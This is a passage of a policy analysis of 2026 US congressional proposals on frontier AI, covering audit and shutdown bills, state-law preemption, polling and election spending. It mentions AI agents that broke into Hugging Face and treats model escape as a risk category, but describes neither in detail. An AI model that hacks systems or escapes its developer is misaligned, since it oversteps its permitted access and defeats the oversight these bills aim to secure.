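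The most important addition is a power to suspend development. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN. Because the power covers internal use, it could reach an unreleased model like the one involved in the Hugging Face hack, which the Kill Switch Act might miss. But officials would have to show that a catastrophe was imminent. The agents that broke into Hugging Face killed nobody, so the secretary would have needed evidence that they might soon do something far worse.

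Section 9(b) would leave state rules that protect minors in place but bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The clause is narrow, but state frontier laws deal mostly with these three subjects, so it would still remove nearly everything the letter's signatories wanted to protect.

Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising the bill. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that wants a single national standard, was not one of them. By November the bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties.

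On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would replace this ceiling with a floor. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says, citing Politico, that the bill would also require developers to report more kinds of safety incident. It would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

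If federal law sets a floor for state laws, Congress would need to say whether courts should compare each duty separately or each law as a whole. If the federal law required incident reports within 72 hours, a state law that required them within 24 hours would survive, and one that allowed 15 days would not. But a state law might allow 15 days and cover many more kinds of incident, making it weaker in one respect and stronger in another.

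Trahan's revision meets the letter's demand on state law, but there is little reason to think the letter caused the change. It was addressed to senators. The 203 state legislators had already attacked the three-year freeze in June, and Lieu told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that he would reject a federal ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast. The Democrats had also just won the House, so Trahan had less need to please Republicans. None of the reported changes would have the government write the safety standards itself.

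The bill also falls short on openness. The signatories asked for transparent evaluations, but the FRONTIER Act as introduced would exempt assessment reports from freedom of information requests (PolicyRisk, 2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, because a report on how to get past a model's safeguards would help criminals. A public summary with the dangerous details removed would serve both transparency and security.

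### The Senate's competing drafts

The letter was aimed at a draft by Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, who had not released the text. According to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story republished by Ya Libnan, the senators were considering giving developers a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking these precautions and could send government auditors to test its products.

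Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft bill would also let the government block the release of certain models, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The same part of the draft would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks.

A duty of care suits a technology that changes every few months, because what counts as reasonable can change without a new law. But a company may not find out what was reasonable until officials or a court tell it. For the letter's signatories, the main question is who decides what is reasonable. If Commerce published detailed requirements, the duty would come close to a government standard. If a company could satisfy the duty by following its own plan or common industry practice, the companies would in effect set their own standard.

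*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that negotiators disagreed about how far to go, including who should test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Newsquawk relayed a report by Punchbowl News that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold. That is thin evidence, but if it is right, one company influenced the timing more than a letter from 20 organisations did.

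Warner did not back the Senate draft, because he thought too much of it dealt with reporting incidents after they happened. He introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 with Schatz and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. On 29 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, cites Warner's office as saying that Cruz objected. Cruz was negotiating a rival bill, so he had a reason to object whatever he thought of Warner's.

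The sponsors' earlier proposals give some idea of what they want. In July, Sen. Warner's office (2026) announced a Secure AI Development Act, which would require secure testing of the most advanced models before deployment and create a voluntary incident-reporting system. Schatz had led the fight against Trump's order on state laws. A bill that combined those positions would meet much of what the letter asks for. But the July proposal was a separate bill, so the September bill may place different requirements on companies, and it may not reflect Schatz's position on state law.

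Three weeks after the letter, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released the framework that most closely matched it. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that she wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for dangerous systems, with continuous testing by government and independent experts. Independent auditors would check that a developer met federal safeguards before it released a model.

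It is less clear whether the standards would bind anyone. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* welcomed NIST's role because the agency's guidance is usually voluntary, and criticized Cantwell for not addressing the differences between state laws. If companies could ignore the standards, the coalition would get much less than it wanted. Her framework is an outline, so she could still make the standards mandatory or voluntary.

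| Proposal | Who decides what is safe enough | Outside evaluation | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June | Developer writes a plan | Licensed auditors every six months | Three-year freeze on laws about building models |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Developer's framework, with a federal power to suspend | Licensed assessors | No new duties on transparency, audits or incident reports |
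| Trahan's outline, November | No reported change | Adds audits of recursive self-improvement | Displaces only weaker laws |
| Klobuchar-Cruz-Thune draft, September | Duty of reasonable care, with details unsettled | Government auditors, with testing in dispute | Blocks state laws on certain risks |
| Cantwell's framework, October | NIST, perhaps with binding force | Government and independent testers, audits before release | Not addressed |

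The drafts moved furthest towards the coalition's position on audits, which nearly everyone in the negotiations had come to accept in some form, and least on having the government set the standards. This was partly because writing a good safety standard for frontier AI requires knowledge that the companies mostly have and the government mostly lacks. Legislators therefore found it easier to require audits than to specify the standard for passing them.

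### What the AI companies want

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI bills and offered to cooperate voluntarily with the federal government. By September 2026 it was calling for mandatory national safety rules. Anthropic went further in October and circulated its own bill.

Anthropic's draft would make large developers test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each developer and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Commerce could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model that posed a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the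 model's escape from its developer. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

That last clause would rule out the Kill Switch Act, which gives the power to Homeland Security. It also makes sense as a response to the June export directive, which kept Anthropic's most advanced models suspended for nearly three weeks. Under the draft, a judge would have had to approve the suspension first. Requiring a judge's approval protects against political abuse, but a hearing takes time, and the government would have to prove its case when it knew least about what the model was doing.

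The draft would also override some state laws, including in California. In June, Anthropic wrote that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Overriding state laws is consistent with that statement only if the draft counts as a strong federal law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading companies had done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

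The wider industry cares more about having one set of rules. CCIA, a trade group, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, while the letter is about frontier models.

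### One national rule in exchange for state powers

The best argument for the trade is that states would give up little. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies three states with frontier AI laws (California, New York and Illinois), all of which rely on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. The FRONTIER Act would add licensed assessors and a federal power to stop a model, and it would protect people in the other 47 states too. The federal government also has the intelligence agencies and classified information needed to judge whether a model could help build a weapon. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, thinks Washington should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. A group that fears catastrophe might be foolish to refuse a ceiling if Republicans won't vote for the bill without one.

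Companies also have a fair complaint about inconsistent rules. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports an example from CCIA president Matt Schruers of laws that require companies to verify users' ages while limiting the personal data they may collect to do it. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. But nearly all must concern something other than frontier safety, because only three states have frontier laws, and those are similar enough that one company can fairly easily comply with all three.

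The best argument against the trade is that a federal duty protects people only to the extent that it is enforced. Suppose that state laws provide one unit of protection and an enforced federal law would provide three. If the federal law displaces the state laws and the administration ignores it, people get nothing. On those invented numbers, the trade is worth making only if the chance of enforcement is better than one in three. If the federal law is instead a floor that leaves state laws in place, people keep their one unit even when the federal law isn't enforced. Trump said in September that existing authorities were adequate, so advocates have reason to worry about how vigorously his officials would enforce new ones. The June draft would also have let the federal government freeze a state's lawsuit against a company by filing its own.

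Many of the ideas also come from the states. Anthropic's draft borrows language from California, and the Kill Switch Act closely resembles a bill that California's governor vetoed. A three-year freeze would stop states from trying anything new in the affected areas, and "three years is a lifetime in AI," as Fiefia put it. Advocates would also lose bargaining power, because companies come to Congress partly to get relief from the states and would have much less reason to agree to anything else once they got it.

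Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested a way to give companies more consistency without a ceiling on state protections. Congress would match the strongest state protections and leave any remaining conflicts to ordinary conflict preemption, under which federal law prevails when a company can't obey both laws or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals. If the federal law were strong enough, states would have little reason to add to it. The proposal is attractive in principle, but Republicans would have to accept the strictest rules in the country and still leave states free to go further.

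The two sides disagree about whether federal officials would enforce the law and whether a floor could pass. Someone who trusts the officials and thinks a floor is hopeless should take the trade. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections. That made a floor more plausible in Congress, but Trump would still have to sign the bill or Congress would have to override his veto.

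### How coalitions break

Preemption can divide a bill's sponsors as easily as it divides advocates. Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's floor by the end of November, and she was considering going ahead without him. Moving the text towards the letter's terms may therefore have lost the bill the support of its leading Republican. Industry also has trouble holding together a coalition for preemption. NetChoice disliked the audits that came with it, and Republicans such as Roy and Fiefia object to taking power from the states even when their own president asks them to.

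Carve-outs can also divide a coalition. The five-year deal of 2025 and the FRONTIER Act both protected state rules for children. A child safety group that gets such an exception has what matters most to it and may not work hard to defend a state's power to audit AI laboratories. It could still stay with the coalition out of loyalty, or because it expects to need the AI safety groups later. Coalition members also compete for committee time. Cruz cancelled a markup on AI before the August recess because he wanted to concentrate on child safety, so the child safety groups gained time that other members had hoped to use.

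A demand about jobs is harder to agree on. The teachers' and flight attendants' unions opposed the June draft partly because they saw it as a gift to billionaires at workers' expense. The letter mentions "the future of American communities" but contains no demand on employment. Adding one might attract unions, whose members can press many more offices than a think tank can. It would also give a conservative signatory such as the Institute for Family Studies more to disagree with, and could lose Republicans who would accept a safety test but not new labour law.

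Whether to work with AI companies may be the most divisive question. Companies have lawyers who can draft a bill and engineers who know which tests work, and their support makes it harder for opponents to claim that regulation would destroy the industry. But the signatories wrote that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". Anthropic's draft is close enough to their terms to tempt some of them, since it requires independent evaluation and gives the government a way to stop a model. However, it also overrides state laws and lets companies write their own safety plans. Supporting the draft would be most awkward for ARI, because it published the letter and Leicht has linked it to Public First, which Anthropic helps fund.

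## Public opinion, constituent pressure and election money

A senator who gets a letter from advocacy groups will want to know whether voters agree with it, and the groups have polls that suggest most do. The groups also get constituents to call and write to Congress. Since 2025, both supporters and opponents of binding limits have spent heavily on elections.

### An 86% majority for an off switch

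Lieu and Moran's press release introducing the AI Kill Switch Act, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), claimed that 86% of voters "support requiring this exact kind of guaranteed shutdown capability". The figure comes from an AI Policy Institute (AIPI) poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, six weeks before the bill was introduced. AIPI asked them whether they agreed with the statement "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems." According to AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), 86% agreed, 6% disagreed and 9% were not sure.

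"Exact" is too strong, because the statement doesn't mention the government, and the most contested part of the bill would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to use its switch. Someone could agree with the statement and still prefer Senator Kennedy's version, which leaves the decision to the company. The AI Policy Institute concedes in its report on the survey, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), that the question specified no mechanism.

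The question's format probably raised the 86% figure too. People who answer surveys tend to agree with statements, and AIPI gave them no reason to disagree with this one. Two questions earlier, it had asked them to agree that there was "a serious risk of losing control" of AI and that Congress should address it. Support was lower when AIPI included critics' arguments, at 65% for a formal safety review before release and 59% for government testing for national security risks. Those are still comfortable majorities, and they are better evidence than the 86% because AIPI had given respondents an argument against each proposal.

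AIPI recruited its respondents through Cint, a marketplace for opt-in online panels, and weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote. The stated margin of error of 4.2 points is calculated as if the respondents were close to a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is also close to the AI Policy Network, which endorsed the Kill Switch Act. In AIPI's *New Polling* (2026), the Network's Mark Beall calls the Institute's surveys "our polling". But Lieu's office cited the figure as though it came from a neutral pollster. The connection doesn't make the answers false, and AIPI deserves credit for publishing the full wording of its surveys.

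### The same ban with 63% support and with 21%

AIPI's June survey also shows how much support for a policy can depend on the alternative offered. AIPI asked people to choose between pairs of policies, two of which included what it called a ban. The policy was really a pause, since it would make it illegal to build AI more powerful than today's only until research had proved such systems safe. The wording of the ban barely changed between the two questions, and the same people answered both.

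| Choice | All voters | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the ban to no regulation | 63% | 73% | 56% | 60% |
| Preferred the ban to regulatory guardrails | 21% | 26% | 18% | 19% |

At least 42% of the sample must have chosen the ban in the first question but not in the second, so about two-thirds of the ban's supporters dropped it when offered a middle option. A group that wants a pause could truthfully say that 63% of voters prefer one to doing nothing, while an industry group could cite the same poll to say that only 21% want one when sensible rules are available. Readers need to know which options respondents were given to interpret either figure.

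AIPI concludes that voters want required safeguards, which beat the ban by 66% to 21% and no regulation by 78% to 8%. But the wording favored the safeguards, describing them as preventing AI from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control and mentioning no cost. AIPI claims in its report that the central questions included the counterargument, but the published wording of these questions contains none. The safeguards would presumably have lost some support as well if the questions had mentioned more expensive products or a smaller lead over China.

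Gallup ran a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that former Google chief Eric Schmidt founded to help America compete with China and that has no obvious wish to slow AI down. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep its safety and data security rules even if AI advanced more slowly as a result. Only 9% preferred speed. Because the result went against the sponsor's interests and the question stated the tradeoff, this is strong evidence that the public favours some rules. It is weaker evidence for any particular rule, because many people who want their data kept safe have never thought about superintelligence.

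None of these questions measured how much people cared, so a voter who chose the ban with little thought counts as much as one who would give up a weekend to support it.

### "Too fast"

In September 2026, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked American adults about the pace of AI's development. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".

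Other pollsters get similar figures. In February, the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who say so at 63%, even though respondents could say they were not sure, and 16% did. If many of those who say "too fast" were guessing, that option should have lowered the share. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

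It is less clear how far the parties agree. YouGov (2026) found a small gap at the end of May, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans saying that AI was advancing too quickly. The September poll found a much wider gap, between about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans. During September, Sanders took up the cause of banning superintelligence and Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown, so some Republicans may have followed Trump. But the two pollsters used different methods, which could easily explain the difference between their results. One of them would need to repeat its question to show whether opinion had changed.

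The polls also differ on age. AIPI found that 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those over 64, but the September poll found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. The questions were different, but panels that people choose to join also have a poor record with young adults, some of whom click through surveys for the reward. A group deciding whether to campaign on campuses or in retirement communities should not rely on AIPI's figures alone.

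### How highly voters rank AI

In the September poll, about eight in ten adults called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting the workforce. People rated each goal separately and did not have to choose among them.

Some of the November exit polling has the same problem. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. This does not show that a majority voted on AI, because a voter can call several things a major factor, and the question combined AI with data centres, which people dislike for their noise and their effect on electricity bills. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) noted just before the election that voters did not yet rank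 AI high among the issues that decide their votes. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast that often covers AI risk, guessed afterwards that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important driver of the vote. He wants much stricter rules, so he had little reason to understate AI's importance.

Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that people backed six policies, including a kill switch and incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Advocates can therefore win support for these policies without mentioning extinction, but they can't present the 86% as people who are afraid of losing control of AI. The test messages presented the policies as necessary if companies didn't take safety seriously, which made the policies harder to oppose.

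When a rule is popular but few people base their vote on it, a legislator can safely support it or do nothing. This gives the groups a reason to find the minority who care a lot and get them to say so.

### Form emails and phone scripts

An online message tool makes contacting Congress quick. A supporter enters their address, and the tool finds their representative and senators and fills in a prepared letter with the supporter's name at the bottom. The supporter can edit the letter but usually doesn't. In the congressional office, software groups identical messages, an intern or junior aide records the subject and position, and everyone in the group gets the same reply. The member is more likely to see a count of the messages than to read one.

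5 Calls does something similar by phone. It gives visitors a number and a short script, and reminds them to leave a full street address if they reach voicemail so that the office will count the call.

ControlAI says it has helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages to their elected officials. This shows that it can get many people to fill in a form about superintelligence, which few organisations could have done in 2023. If each person wrote once to their representative and both senators, about 65,000 people took part, or roughly 150 in each House district of some 760,000 people. ControlAI doesn't publish the number of senders or say where they live. The messages asked for a ban on superintelligence, so Lieu can't count them as support for his bill.

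The best experiments on whether messages to legislators work come from state legislatures. Bergan (2009), in *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?*, randomly chose which New Hampshire legislators would get emails from supporters of a smoking ban, and found that the emails substantially affected how legislators voted. Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, found that phone calls raised a Michigan legislator's chance of supporting an anti-bullying bill by about 12 percentage points.

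Those large effects may not carry over to Congress. A member of the New Hampshire House represents about 3,400 people and has no personal staff, so a dozen emails on one subject stand out. In surveys by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, aides report that visits and individually written messages sway an undecided member much more than form emails do. Aides may misjudge what sways their employers. Still, ControlAI might achieve more with 50 personal letters to one committee member in the week before a markup than with thousands of identical emails sent from around the country over a year.

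Constituents have some room to change a congressional office's position. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019) surveyed senior aides and found that the aides systematically misjudged what people in their districts thought. Aides who relied more on conservative and business groups for information were further off. An aide who hears about AI mostly from companies could well underestimate how many constituents want rules.

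### A mistake in the call material

ControlAI also wrote the explanation of the AI Kill Switch Act that appears above the script on 5 Calls, which wrongly states that the bill would make companies "submit systems for mandatory testing before deployment". The draft that Lieu posted covers kill switches, incident reports and shutdown orders, but doesn't require developers to test a model before releasing it. The sponsors' summary of the bill they introduced doesn't mention such a requirement either. The claim fits the Hawley and Blumenthal bill much better, since that bill would bar a developer that refused testing from deploying its system.

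The script omits the claim, so a caller who reads it word for word asks only for the representative's support and says nothing false. But if an aide asks why the bill matters, a caller who answers from the explanation will describe a different bill. ControlAI endorsed H.R. 9917 and should have known its contents. The text also mentions a break-in to "the agency's classified systems" without naming an agency earlier, so somebody may have shortened it in a hurry.

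### The walkout and the freeze

Irreplaceable called a National Walkout to Freeze AI for 20 October 2026, two weeks before the midterm elections. It listed 18 partner organisations, nearly all from the left. Two of them, Public Citizen and Humans in Control, had signed the September letter to Senate leaders, which set minimum terms that would have let AI development continue under federal standards. An organisation can consistently march for a freeze and sign a letter setting out the weaker limits it would accept. But a Republican senator who received the letter could cite the walkout as evidence that the signatories really want a freeze.

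A list of partners doesn't show how many people walked out. Irreplaceable began signing people up while it was still confirming sites. Congress can easily miss a walkout held in scattered places on a Tuesday unless many people join it.

In early December, Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modeled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, according to the Associated Press. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets aside 2027 for building a coalition and 2028 for getting candidates to commit, and expects binding federal rules by 1 January 2030. Wiblin thinks companies may fully automate AI research as early as 2027. If he is right, the freeze would come after the development it was meant to prevent. The group could reply that movements take time and that asking for a freeze now may produce smaller measures sooner.

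The plan starts from public anger about data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and AI's effects on children. This is sensible because voters already care about these issues but rank AI itself low among their concerns. The risk is that people who join because of their electricity bills will leave when those bills fall.

### What the nuclear freeze achieved

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. *Freeze AI!*, a sympathetic account in The Nation that draws on Henry Maar's history of the movement, describes how fast the idea spread. Voters in three Massachusetts state senate districts approved it in 1980. In June 1982 about a million people rallied for it in New York. Freeze proposals passed that year in nearly all the places that voted on them, which together held about a third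 of the American electorate. Polls put support at 70% or more.

In 1983 the House passed a symbolic nuclear freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but later that month it voted money for the MX, a new intercontinental missile. The Senate rejected the freeze that autumn. In December, just after some 100 million Americans watched a television film about nuclear war, 24% of people told Gallup that nuclear war was the country's most important problem, more than named any other. Eleven months later Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who had endorsed it. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to a freeze.

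The nuclear freeze movement failed to get what it asked for, even though it had more supporters than the AI groups have and its issue topped voters' worries. Maar concludes that public pressure still made the peace of the late 1980s possible, because it pushed Reagan towards arms control, and the United States and the Soviet Union eventually cut their arsenals by more than 80%. Some of the evidence is quite direct. Reagan wrote in his diary that *The Day After*, a film that a freeze activist had publicized, had left him "greatly depressed". In a private document, where he had no reason to flatter the movement, Reagan's national security adviser, William Clark, wrote that officials should keep secret that the activists had their attention.

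But the big agreements came only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985 with a failing economy to rescue, and Reagan's admirers credit them to the weapons build-up that the freeze would have stopped. The Clark document shows that the movement worried the White House, but not that a treaty depended on the movement.

Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Rothman illustrates his article with an earlier AI protest, on 21 March 2026, where people called for a pause outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. The Washington Free Beacon also argues against relying on treaties. It notes that five countries had nuclear weapons when the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty was ratified and four more have acquired them since, and it credits American military protection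 with keeping the number that low. That may be right, but four more in over half a century is far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he warned of 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s.

Forsberg's nuclear freeze proposal applied to both superpowers, so supporters could answer questions about the Russians. Aroneanu argues for an AI freeze mainly to give Congress time to write a law, but that law would bind only American companies. A campaign that copies the nuclear freeze therefore needs its own answer to questions about China, and it also needs Republican support. Randy Kehler, who put the first nuclear freeze proposal on the ballot, later regretted his alliance with politicians who had joined only because they disliked Reagan.

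### The two election networks

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025, wants light federal rules in place of state ones. It copied the approach of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which raised a very large sum, attacked a few opponents, and supported allies in both parties. Leading the Future's affiliate Think Big supports Democrats, and its affiliate American Mission supports Republicans. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, can buy issue advertisements.

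Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings identify the main backers. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) used them to trace $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. HR NEWS, however, attributes the $125 million figure to the network's own accounting and notes that the main committee's filing showed $50.3 million raised directly.

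Brad Carson, who co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, set up Public First to support candidates who want stricter AI rules. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by the summer or autumn of 2026, and Scripps News reports that half came from Anthropic. Anthropic barred the group from using $20 million of Anthropic's money in federal elections. If the same condition covers Anthropic's other $20 million, Public First Action had at most $40 million of the total for federal elections.

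| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |
| Best-known backers | Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |

The election results in NDTV Profit's syndicated report *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* seem to show that Leading the Future did better, but it gave much of its money to candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. The Intercept's analysis of FEC records, relayed by HR NEWS, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and then largely stopped. Only 5% of their direct spending up to late October went to contested general elections.

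The totals are also hard to reconcile with the filings. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, which summarises reporting by TechCrunch, puts Leading the Future's spending on primaries at $27.4 million. That would leave about $23 million of the Intercept's total for Public First, far below the $63 million Public First claims. Late spending, transfers to other committees and issue advertising by the nonprofit could explain the difference, but an outsider can't tell how much each contributed.

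### Three races

Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's frontier AI law, lost the Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him through Think Big, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

Both sides treated this as a victory for industry money, but the losing side spent almost twice as much. Early attacks may have been the first thing most voters heard about Bores, in which case the $8 million spent first had more effect than the $15 million spent second. Or voters may have preferred another candidate for reasons unrelated to the spending, since they could not have learned much about his opponents from it. The race is weak evidence that a super PAC can buy a seat, but better evidence that it can make supporting AI rules politically risky. A legislator elsewhere who saw $23 million spent on one primary might decide to work on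 something else. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project thinks the industry spending was meant to have that effect.

Leading the Future lost some financial support over the victory. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, announced in October that he would not give again.

In South Carolina, committees linked to Leading the Future spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. Graham won 46.5% of the vote and lost to Annie Andrews, in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Carson told Politico that Graham's defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*). When Andrews campaigned on technology, she focused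 on protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools. Democrats also won in Texas and other places where Republicans had seemed safe, so Graham might well have lost even if nobody had mentioned AI. The committees spent most of their money when she was already in trouble, so her defeat shows little except that they couldn't save her.

Public First had more success backing Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs her party's House commission on AI. One of its super PACs spent more than $1.6 million to help her beat Nida Allam in the March primary. Miller and colleagues write that Foushee won easily, while NDTV Profit describes the win as narrow. If it was narrow, the money could have decided the race. It probably had less effect on AI policy, because Allam was challenging Foushee from the left and was unlikely to side with the AI industry.

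AI as an issue did help some candidates, mostly because of local anger about data centres. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas used that anger to defeat Republican incumbents, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Members of Congress can see from those votes that AI companies are unpopular, but not whether voters want audits or a kill switch. A member could satisfy many of these voters with a law about electricity prices.

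### What each side says about the other's money

Leading the Future's first advertisement against Bores claimed that he was backed by "groups funded by convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried", the cryptocurrency executive who gave to effective altruist causes before his arrest. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* calls this inaccurate. Bores had taken donations from people associated with effective altruism, and Bankman-Fried had once funded some of the movement's groups, but those links don't show that Bankman-Fried's money supported Bores.

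Opponents of Leading the Future describe it as a handful of very rich men trying to frighten Congress. Bores, a state legislator, blamed AI "oligarchs" for his defeat, and Public Citizen calls super PACs of this kind "corporate supremacist". A few donors do supply most of Leading the Future's money, but the same is true of Public First, whose largest known donor sells AI and competes with OpenAI. In the Bores race, two groups of AI investors and executives backed opposite sides. Both networks have a nonprofit that can keep donors' names private.

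Some of the advertising hardly mentions AI. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, describes a Leading the Future ad for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, that praised him as a "Trump conservative" who would promote American technology investment but never referred to AI directly. Presumably the donors did not think voters shared their views on AI, or the ad would have stated them.

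### What the money bought

Supporters of strict rules gained some experienced legislators. Scott Wiener, who wrote the California bill that the Kill Switch Act resembles, won a House seat after Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting him. Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, also won a House seat. Both will know far more about writing AI legislation than most new members.

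The victories of candidates backed by Leading the Future are harder to interpret. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* lists Jay Obernolte among the candidates the group helped in the June primaries. Two days after his primary, Obernolte published his draft with Trahan, which combined audits with a freeze on some state laws, so the group may have been happy with him. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's biggest beneficiaries, now talks about federal guardrails. In Florida, the network spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship after publicly supporting the state AI rules that its donors oppose.

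## Getting a bill through Congress

The candidates the two election networks helped elect take their seats on 3 January 2027. Until then, every AI bill is before the old Congress, and most of the bills that would limit frontier AI have not left the committees that first received them.

| Bill | Introduced | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | September 2025 | No date for a vote as of mid-September |
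| American Leadership in AI Act (Obernolte, Lieu) | April 2026 | No committee markup |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | July 2026 | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | July 2026 | With two House committees while Trahan rewrites it |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | September 2026 | Paul blocked it on the Senate floor |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Warner) | September 2026 | Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor |
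| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | September 2026 | In committee, with Sanders still arguing for it on the floor |

Controversy is only part of the reason AI bills stall. The American Leadership in AI Act packages more than 20 earlier proposals, and its sponsors led the last Congress's AI task force together. Yet it went seven months without a markup, according to Broadband Breakfast.

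### Kennedy asks for unanimous consent

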